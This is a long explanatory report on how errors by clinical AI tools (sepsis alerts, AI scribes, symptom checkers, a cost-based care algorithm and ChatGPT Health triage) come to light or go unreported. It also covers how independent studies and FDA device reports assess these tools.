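Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, refused to follow a sepsis protocol. An alert had flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that fluids could end up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The alert may have been correct, because a dialysis patient can have sepsis. The danger came from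 the standard treatment that the hospital had attached to it, so a report that blamed the AI could have led investigators to examine the alert instead of the treatment protocol.

Nurses at UC Davis also complained about the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. Beebe said that its alerts were vague and that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. It's hard to know how much the complaints contributed. UC Davis had run the sensor alongside its usual monitoring and had to decide after the pilot whether to adopt it, so someone would weigh the nurses' experience then, whereas the sepsis alert was already part of the hospital's routine.

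### A false diagnosis of diabetes in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. He took it for an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked about the diagnosis and they looked through his records together. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), published by Fortune, reported that the records contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, which recorded type 2 diabetes and listed drugs and doses. The summary also said that he had come to hospital with chest pain that was probably due to heart disease, when he had had tonsillitis.

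The patient asked for his full records and took the story to Fortune. A doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS) called the incident a "one-off case of human error". A staff member had spotted the mistakes and started to correct the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version. The doctor added that a person must review every document before the practice files it. Anima did not answer Fortune's questions, and Nolan reports no change to the software.

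The staff member's slip explains how the false summary got into the record, but not why the software wrote it. The summary gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City", which looks like placeholder text. The tool may have summarised a sample document instead of the patient's own letter, in which case it could have done the same to other people. Anima could have checked, but the practice had little reason to ask once it had attributed the incident to a distracted employee.

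Other patients in England have found errors in notes by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record. Their complaints to local branches of Healthwatch, the official patient watchdog, led to the research in Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes some of the cases. One patient received a letter saying they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage, because the scribe had left out the word "null" from a test result. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told the patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

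Patients are well placed to catch this kind of error because they were in the room and know which drugs they take, whereas a doctor who opens the record six months later has only the note. But patients can't correct a note they never see, and an NHS employee told Fortune that many elderly or less literate patients might not realise anything was wrong. A false entry can also lead other software, such as a treatment recommender, to give bad advice.

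England's health safety investigator has opened an inquiry into AI scribes and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027, according to Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS*. After studying electronic prescribing, the investigator reported in May 2026 that formal reporting routes did not reliably capture or share safety lessons.

### Public tests of Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health was a London company whose chatbot asked people about their symptoms and suggested what might be wrong. David Watkins, a consultant oncologist at the Royal Marsden hospital, tested it by typing in the symptoms of imaginary patients, and posted videos of the results on Twitter as @DrMurphy11. In a February 2019 video described by LSE, the imaginary patient was a 66-year-old woman with a painful breast lump. The chatbot listed osteoporosis, a bone disease, as one of the most likely diagnoses. Other tests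 suggested it could fail to recognise a heart attack from obvious symptoms.

Watkins could choose the symptoms, so he knew what a safe answer would look like, and he could show the whole exchange on video. Nobody could blame the result on an unusual patient or a colleague's mistake. Clinicians can't easily run this kind of test on a model inside a hospital's record system, such as one that issues sepsis alerts, because it takes its inputs from real patients.

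The complaint still moved slowly. Watkins told Pulse (*Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*) that he first raised concerns in 2017. In May 2018 he asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators, but got no acknowledgement. He went back to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, in February 2019 and received a response that August. He felt the measures needed to protect patients were still not in place, so he revealed his identity at a Royal Society of Medicine conference in February 2020.

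Babylon responded in a statement that called Watkins a "troll" who had run 2,400 tests and posted more than 6,000 "misleading attacks". It said it had repeatedly invited him to meet its doctors and that he had refused. It also admitted some of the faults. According to MedCity News, Babylon's clinicians reviewed about 100 tests that had worried Watkins and found 20 genuine errors. The company said it had corrected them but did not identify them, so outsiders could not check the fixes.

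Twenty errors is 0.8% of 2,400 tests but 20% of 100. Watkins chose symptoms that should raise an alarm, while ordinary users mostly have less serious problems, so neither percentage shows how often the chatbot misled real patients. His tests are better evidence of how the chatbot handled dangerous symptoms, which matters more for safety than its average performance on colds.

*Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (Digital Health, 2020) records that Babylon also said people had used the chatbot millions of times and "not one single patient" had reported harm. This is weak evidence of safety, because patients who stay at home after false reassurance and then have a heart attack may blame bad luck, or die before they can complain.

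The MHRA met Watkins in October 2020. In December, two of its senior staff wrote to him about the agency's own concerns with Babylon's chatbot, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*. *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021) quoted the letter the following March. In it, Duncan McPherson, the agency's clinical director for devices, wrote, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." But he also explained that several of the issues fell outside the agency's remit, and that new powers over this kind of software would no longer come into force. He could not discuss any specific investigation because of confidentiality. Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about the safety of its product and had imposed no penalty.

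More than three years after his first complaint, Watkins had a private letter agreeing with him, and the company had fixed 20 errors. Other doctors couldn't find out whether their colleagues had complained too. The MHRA refused a freedom of information request for doctors' correspondence about Babylon, saying that the Enterprise Act 2002 bars it from releasing information about a business that it obtained through its work as a regulator (*Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)*, 2021). The rule protects companies from unproven accusations, but it also hides any pattern of complaints from the people who might add to it. Babylon went bankrupt in 2023 (Powell, *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, 2026).

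### Why errors go unreported

Automation bias can keep clinicians from noticing an error. Ratwani described simulations in which doctors answered patients' messages using an AI draft that contained an error, and 75% of the doctors missed it. This is a serious problem for the many vendors and hospitals that rely on human review as their main safeguard. Jeff Breslin, a nurse in Michigan who trains other nurses, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

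Some clinicians notice an error but feel they have to follow the recommendation. In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm freely, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. A union's survey may attract nurses with grievances, so the 24% could well be too high for nurses as a whole.

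Clinicians get used to alerts that are very often wrong. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Beebe told the Associated Press, in a story the Manila Bulletin ran as *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, that with so many false alarms it was hard to tell when an alert was accurate. Clinicians on a busy shift don't report every false alarm. The worst alerts can produce few reports because clinicians already know about them and expect nothing to change.

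Doctors may also see correcting AI as part of their job. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners (GPs), included 141 respondents who used AI scribes. Of these, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. That summer the MHRA asked doctors to report all suspected inaccuracies through its Yellow Card scheme, the national system for reporting side effects and device problems. One GP who did not use scribes commented in Pulse that this seemed odd, since the notes were presumably only a first draft. A doctor who thinks this way will correct the note without reporting the error, so the vendor may never learn that its product keeps confusing two drugs.

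Even staff who file a report may not know that AI was involved. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority searched its statewide reporting system, the largest patient safety database of its kind in the US, for events involving AI. Its *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) found very few reports in which AI had caused or contributed to the problem. In one, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent result. Most of the reports in the sample described AI catching or preventing a problem, such as a finding on a scan that a person had missed.

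This may reflect how people write reports more than how AI performs. A report about software finding a tumour that a radiologist missed has to mention the software, but a report about a doctor following a poor recommendation may describe only the wrong treatment. The agency warned that it was probably missing some AI errors, and asked staff to write "AI" and the product's name in their reports.

#### The veterans' hospitals

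The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allowed them to enter patient information. For its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues and found that 79 were clinical, mostly for writing medical notes. It then searched the VA's incident system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none.

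The tools had very likely made mistakes. The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which the hallucination rate was 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. VA clinicians may have corrected many such errors before saving their notes. But the incident system had no category for AI, and the VA had no way to identify which notes had been written with a chat tool. If a patient received the wrong drug because of one of those notes, an investigator could read the note without learning where the mistake came from.

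The VA's patient safety centre anticipated part of this problem and in 2025 asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the incident system, to add AI to the menu of causes, but no decision followed. The VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and left responsibility with the user. They did not apply the testing and monitoring that the VA required for its AI scribe, even though many of the shared prompts did much the same job. The inspectors rejected the comparison because the chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages.

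VA OIG (2026) published a warning in January, before finishing the review, because it considered the risk to patients too serious to wait. The VA's safety centre then joined the body that assesses AI. It now plans to add an AI category to the incident system and teach staff to report AI errors. The department accepted the inspectors' three recommendations, one of them only in principle, with a target date of April 2027. The new category should help when staff know AI was involved, but it won't help an investigator reading an unlabelled note.

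### ECRI's survey and its channel for AI errors

ECRI, an American non-profit that evaluates medical technology, surveyed 124 people in 2026 to find out how common AI errors are. Most were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of those surveyed, 31% said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

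These percentages represent about 38 people who had seen a suspect output and about 11 who knew of an error that affected care. In a random sample of this size, the 9% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but the respondents were not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, but safety leaders spend less time at the bedside than nurses do and may never hear about most errors. Nobody checked whether the outputs were wrong, and two respondents from one hospital could have described the same incident.

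The survey also can't show how often AI makes mistakes, because the 9% is a share of respondents, and a person who saw one error in 10,000 uses counts the same as a person who saw one in ten. The 35% who were unsure may be the most informative figure, since these are mostly people whose job is to know about safety problems.

In late August 2026, ECRI opened its Problem Reporting Network to reports of AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network has collected reports about medical devices and other health technology since 1972. Clinicians and healthcare organisations can now use it to report a suspected AI error confidentially and free of charge, whether or not the error reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate and share their findings with the person who reported it. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI can send a hazard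 report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators, with advice on how to reduce the risk.

The new channel avoids some of the obstacles inside hospitals. A nurse whose manager has dismissed a complaint can take it to engineers elsewhere, and the promise of a reply gives busy people a reason to report. ECRI also runs a patient safety organisation that has gathered more than 8 million reports, so it has long experience of finding patterns. But the network is voluntary, and it still depends on someone recognising that AI was involved. The national AI incident systems that others have proposed would also depend on this. ECRI addressed its appeal to clinicians and healthcare organisations, so a patient like the man in London would probably need a clinician to make the report.

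ECRI's investigators will also need evidence of what the software did. They may be able to reproduce a fixed-rule alert but not a language model's answer, and the vendor may have updated the model since the incident. Most clinicians would correct a bad draft and save over it, which may leave investigators with nothing to examine.

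## Independent studies of systems already in use

A predictive score usually leaves better evidence than an edited draft, because hospitals store scores with records of what happened to each patient. Researchers can therefore check tens of thousands of predictions at once, even if no clinician noticed a mistake. Such studies have shown that a sepsis alarm used by hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients at one health system, and that software for allocating extra care passed over Black patients in favour of healthier white patients. Outside researchers have no such records for the chatbots that people consult at home, so they test them with invented patients.

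### How an outside evaluation works

Most of these studies are retrospective. To evaluate a sepsis alarm from a hospital's stored data, researchers need to:

1. obtain the scores the software gave to every patient, including those who never set off the alarm
2. decide which patients really had sepsis
3. match the two in time, and discard any score that came too late to help
4. count how often the software was right.

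Doctors can't read 40,000 records to decide who had sepsis, so researchers write a rule that a computer can apply. For example, a patient might count as having sepsis if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics at about the time an organ began to fail. A rule like this leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, even though they most needed an alarm.

A late warning can look like a success. If a doctor orders antibiotics at 2pm and the alarm sounds at 4pm, the software has correctly identified a sepsis patient, but the doctor has learned nothing new from it.

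The researchers can then calculate the alarm's sensitivity (the share of sepsis patients it flags) and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have sepsis). With a lower threshold, the alarm flags more of the patients who have sepsis, but usually a larger share of its warnings are false.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it, whatever the threshold. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5. A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms, because so few hospital patients have sepsis that even a small error rate among the others adds up to many patients.

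### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, the records company, released its sepsis model in 2018, and by 2021 about 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it. Fierce Healthcare reported that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan described their study, published in June 2021, as the model's first independent validation.

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic's sepsis model scored each patient every 15 minutes. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. This definition gave 2,552 cases, or 7% of stays. The study used Michigan Medicine's alarm threshold, a score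 of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

In an independent study, Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians were already recognising.

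The study's counts work out as follows for every 1,000 hospital stays, with rounding:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 |
| No alarm | 44 | 774 |

The alarm missed 44 of 66 sepsis patients (a sensitivity of 33%) and sounded for 159 people who didn't have sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they reassessed patients at every high score, they would need 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). When the alarm stayed silent, the patient was free of sepsis 95% of the time, but a program that never sounded would have been right 93% of the time.

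Most of the 22 patients the alarm caught got antibiotics promptly anyway. In the whole study, only 183 patients, or about five per 1,000 stays, had sepsis, set off the alarm and had not received timely antibiotics. The alarm could have helped these patients most.

#### Epic's objections

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic told Healthcare IT News the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one to reduce false alarms.

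This doesn't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital picks. With a higher threshold, the alarm would also have missed more than the 67% of sepsis patients it already missed. And tuning could not have changed the model much, because the first version used fixed weights for its inputs.

Epic's better argument was that the alarm would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Identifying five more patients per 1,000 is a real benefit for a disease that kills so many people, if staff respond to the alarms. But they would have to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183, and *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that Michigan had paused the alarms in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

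Epic also denied that the model was secret, pointing out that customers could see its formula and accuracy figures. Hospitals with their own statisticians could use this information, but patients and outside researchers couldn't see it.

#### What other studies found

A second Michigan study, of about 77,000 adult patients, tested whether the model's accuracy depended on when its scores were taken. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time (an AUC of 0.87) using scores from the whole hospital stay. An evaluation that ignored timing would have used this figure and rated the model as very good. The figure fell to 62% with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that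 the model was picking up clinicians' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first version also performed poorly in two county emergency departments. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison across several hospitals, in which that version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. This fits the complaint of Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse in California who distrusted her hospital's sepsis alert, though the press accounts of her case don't say who made that alert.

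Other evidence favours the model. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reported on a study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, in which Epic's sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes without an increase in harmful treatment. The hospital sent the warnings to emergency department pharmacists as well as clinicians. A mediocre model may still help if it prompts someone to act quickly, and a study of its accuracy alone can't measure that benefit.

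#### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and each hospital trains it on data from its own past patients. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis common in research.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At all four, the new model triggered the alarms while the old one ran silently. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new model did nearly as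 well when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians first suspected sepsis.

This is a clear improvement, but the 60% figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were counted as cases without a warning, the alarm would have caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients (0.6 × 0.7). Many of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that a warning would have added little.

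The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alarms.

A live alarm can also distort its own evaluation. It may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing the new model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, before clinicians could see its scores.

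Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and found between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, depending on the definition. The model's AUC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.85 with the CDC's definition and 0.94 with the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals. But at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, only 6.8% of flagged patients had sepsis under Medicare's definition, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3. Fewer patients met Medicare's definition, so a larger share of those flagged were false alarms, even though the model ranked patients better. Accurate figures from the same study can therefore give conflicting impressions of the model.

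Researchers often count each patient only once when they test these models, for example by using the patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* argues that most such studies are not comprehensive enough. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off several alarms. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, they found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

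Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, while 95 were using the new one.

### An algorithm that mistook cost for need

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex illnesses, and use software to choose whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product. The study used the product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' diagnoses, test results and costs.

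The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3%. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify, averaging 4.8 chronic conditions at the cut-off compared with 3.8. The researchers estimated that if equally ill patients had the same chance of being selected, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. The software therefore rated their needs as lower.

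No doctor could have discovered this from a single patient's record. When someone with diabetes and kidney disease scores just below the cut-off, it doesn't look like an error, because every program needs a cut-off. The patient wouldn't complain either, because few people know that such a ranking exists. The bias appears only when someone compares the health of many Black and white patients with the same score. Even an ordinary validation could have missed it, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the problem by checking the scores against patients' illness, which the hospital cared about, as well as their costs.

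They then contacted the developer, which *The Washington Post* identified as Optum. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%. Optum responded much more constructively than Babylon did to David Watkins, who had tested its symptom checker. But the paper described the change as an experiment, with the aim of including it in a later release, so it doesn't show whether any hospital's patients benefited.

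### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent test of its safety, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February. The researchers wrote 60 cases covering 21 medical specialties, and three doctors decided how urgently each patient needed care. The team then made 16 versions of each case by varying details such as the patient's race, whether they had insurance and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

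The chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than the doctors had. It also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in one asthma case it advised waiting even though it had identified early signs of respiratory failure. The chatbot was supposed to direct suicidal users to a crisis line, but did so less reliably when they described a specific plan to harm themselves.

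OpenAI responded that people are meant to use the product in a continuing conversation, with follow-up questions, and that it was still available only to a limited number of users (quoted in Ticong, 2026, *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*). The company had also said at launch that the tool "isn’t intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). This disclaimer isn't much of a defence, since someone with chest pain who asks whether to go to hospital needs a safe answer whatever the product's official purpose.

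The objection about conversations is more serious, because the test told the chatbot not to ask questions and to choose one of four letters, which stood for options from "monitor at home" to "emergency department now". Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reanalysed the released cases and found that the 52% came from four of the 60. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, which produced 64 responses in total, and 33 of these were not urgent enough. Because the responses were to versions of only four cases, not to 64 separate emergencies, the percentage is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

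Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the basic version of each case to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergencies, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when they asked the models to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

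All of the answers behind the 50% figure told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no such option, so the scorers put them under "within 24–48 hours", and the figure therefore supports the original finding less than it seems to. Most of the free-text answers also told the patient to check something and seek more urgent care if the result was bad. Whether that is safe depends on what the patient does next, which neither study measured. OpenAI may be right that its product does better in a real conversation, but it would need to show this with people who are frightened, vague or in a hurry.

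Another scripted test suggests that users can't rely on a chatbot to express uncertainty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer. The models underrated the urgency of 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time.

### Scripted cases and patient records

Scripted cases let researchers change one detail at a time. If a chatbot sends an insured patient to the emergency department but tells an otherwise identical uninsured patient to wait, the difference can't come from their illnesses. It could still be chance, because the chatbot's answers vary, so researchers should repeat the test. Scripted cases can also include rare emergencies that a single hospital might see once a year.

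But, as with Watkins's tests of Babylon's chatbot, the results don't measure how often a tool misleads people in ordinary use. The 52% would apply to ChatGPT Health's users only if they had emergencies like the four test cases and described them the same way. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the cases gave exact durations and numbers of inhaler puffs, and half included measurements such as vital signs or laboratory values. Real patients leave out some details and get others wrong, which could make the advice better or worse than in the test.

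Patient records show what software did with the patients a hospital treats, gaps and errors included, so researchers can use them to estimate how many patients it misses. The records are less useful for showing what would have happened without the software. If a flagged patient recovers, the alarm may have saved them, or a nurse may already have been on the way. Determining whether the alarm helped requires a trial that compares similar patients with and without it.

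For consumer chatbots, researchers usually can't make even the basic comparison between the advice given and what happened to the patient. OpenAI has the ChatGPT conversations and hospitals have the patient records, but a hospital may not know that a patient asked a chatbot before coming in. To find out how many people stayed at home with a heart attack on ChatGPT's advice, researchers would have to link the conversations to the hospital records with the users' consent.

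### Who can run these studies

Hospitals are best placed to evaluate the software they buy, because they hold both the scores and the outcomes. For the second Michigan study, the hospital had already stored the model's predictions, so the researchers only had to extract and analyse them. Outsiders need a hospital's cooperation, and Obermeyer and colleagues remarked that such audits are hard to do because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary.

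Contracts can restrict what customers publish. Under section 170.403 of the US certification rules for health IT, makers of certified records software may not stop customers from discussing their experience with it, or from telling government agencies and patient safety organisations about hazards. But they can restrict what customers disclose about parts of the software that users don't see, which could include the workings of a model.

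These studies need skilled staff above all. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that hospitals should employ data scientists to test models locally, much as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines. Large academic centres can do this, but a small hospital may have neither the staff nor enough patients. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, even under the broadest definition. At that rate, either hospital might need years to tell whether the alarm worked poorly for its dialysis patients.

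Publication adds further delay. The first Michigan study appeared 20 months after its last patient data were collected, and Dutta and colleagues' paper appeared 19 months after. Wong and colleagues published the first multicentre test of Epic's revised model more than three years after that model's release. A hospital can act on its own results sooner, especially if it repeats the checks automatically, but other hospitals using the same software may be waiting for the paper.

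Scripted tests can be much faster. The ChatGPT Health study came out 47 days after the product's launch, since the researchers needed only access to the chatbot and a set of cases. But the product changes just as fast. In June 2026 OpenAI gave free users a new default model, which it said performed about as well on health questions as its most advanced models, based on its own evaluations (Southern, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, 2026). In July it rolled out a dedicated health section in ChatGPT (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). The study's February results don't show whether the new model or the health section gives safer advice about asthma.

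## Device injury and malfunction reports to the US regulator

The law requires manufacturers to send the FDA reports of suspected deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their medical devices. These reports should therefore cover every device on the US market, including those whose data outside researchers can't get. The agency receives more than two million reports a year, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Only a tiny share concern AI, and many of those lack the detail needed to judge whether the AI was at fault.

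### Who has to report, and when

Suppose a sepsis alarm that legally counts as a medical device fails to sound as a patient deteriorates and dies. The hospital must send a medical device report to both the FDA and the manufacturer once it has information that reasonably suggests the alarm may have caused or contributed to the death. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the report goes to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the hospital doesn't know who made the device. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the same duties for nursing homes, outpatient facilities and surgical centres. Facilities have 10 working days to report a death, according to Chen (2026) in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*.

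If a nurse spots the problem in time and the patient comes to no harm, these rules don't require the hospital to tell anyone. The manufacturer must report any death or serious injury, and also any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. But it usually relies on hospitals to tell it about malfunctions, and they don't have to do so when no one is harmed.

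Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event after they become aware of it, or five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, point out that the regulation recognises that user error, poor labelling and inadequate design can contribute to a reportable event. A company therefore can't fail to report a death just because a doctor misread the AI's score.

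A company doesn't accept blame by reporting an event, and it can deny in the same document that its device had anything to do with the injury. This probably encourages companies to report doubtful cases, but it also means that a report proves very little about whether the device was at fault.

Doctors, patients and relatives can report voluntarily. The FDA also runs MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities whose representatives report device problems.

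The makers of non-device CDS have none of these duties, so the FDA must learn about that software in other ways. In 2026 it asked the public to comment by 13 August on how non-device software, including some decision support, affects patient safety. It will use the comments in a report on the software's risks and benefits. The comments may include useful examples, but a hospital that has a dangerous alert is unlikely to wait for a call for comments.

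### From an event to a database entry

Whoever files the report describes what happened in free text and chooses codes. A manufacturer's report has an event type, usually death, injury or malfunction. It also has codes for what went wrong with the device, from a list of nearly 900, and for what happened to the patient.

The device problem codes describe failures of pumps and implants better than they describe wrong predictions. In one count from openFDA, the agency's data service, updated on 8 September 2026, the most common problem was "Failure to Osseointegrate" (an implant did not fuse with the bone), with 172,790 entries. "Computer Software Problem" had 11,850, and the code for cases where no suitable term exists had 15,295. A risk score that was much too low would probably go under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", along with a great many faulty meter readings,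 so a researcher would have to read the free text to find it.

Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets and anything that identifies the reporter or the hospital. This protects people who report, but it also makes it hard for an outsider who finds five descriptions of the same fault to tell whether they came from five hospitals or one, or even whether they describe a single event. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient all report the same injury, the database contains four records of it.

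Other reports combine many events in one entry. In 2019, the FDA announced it was ending a programme that let manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that summary reporting had continued under exemptions the agency never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the company had chosen a code meaning it had identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study covered all kinds of devices, so it doesn't show how often AI companies do this.

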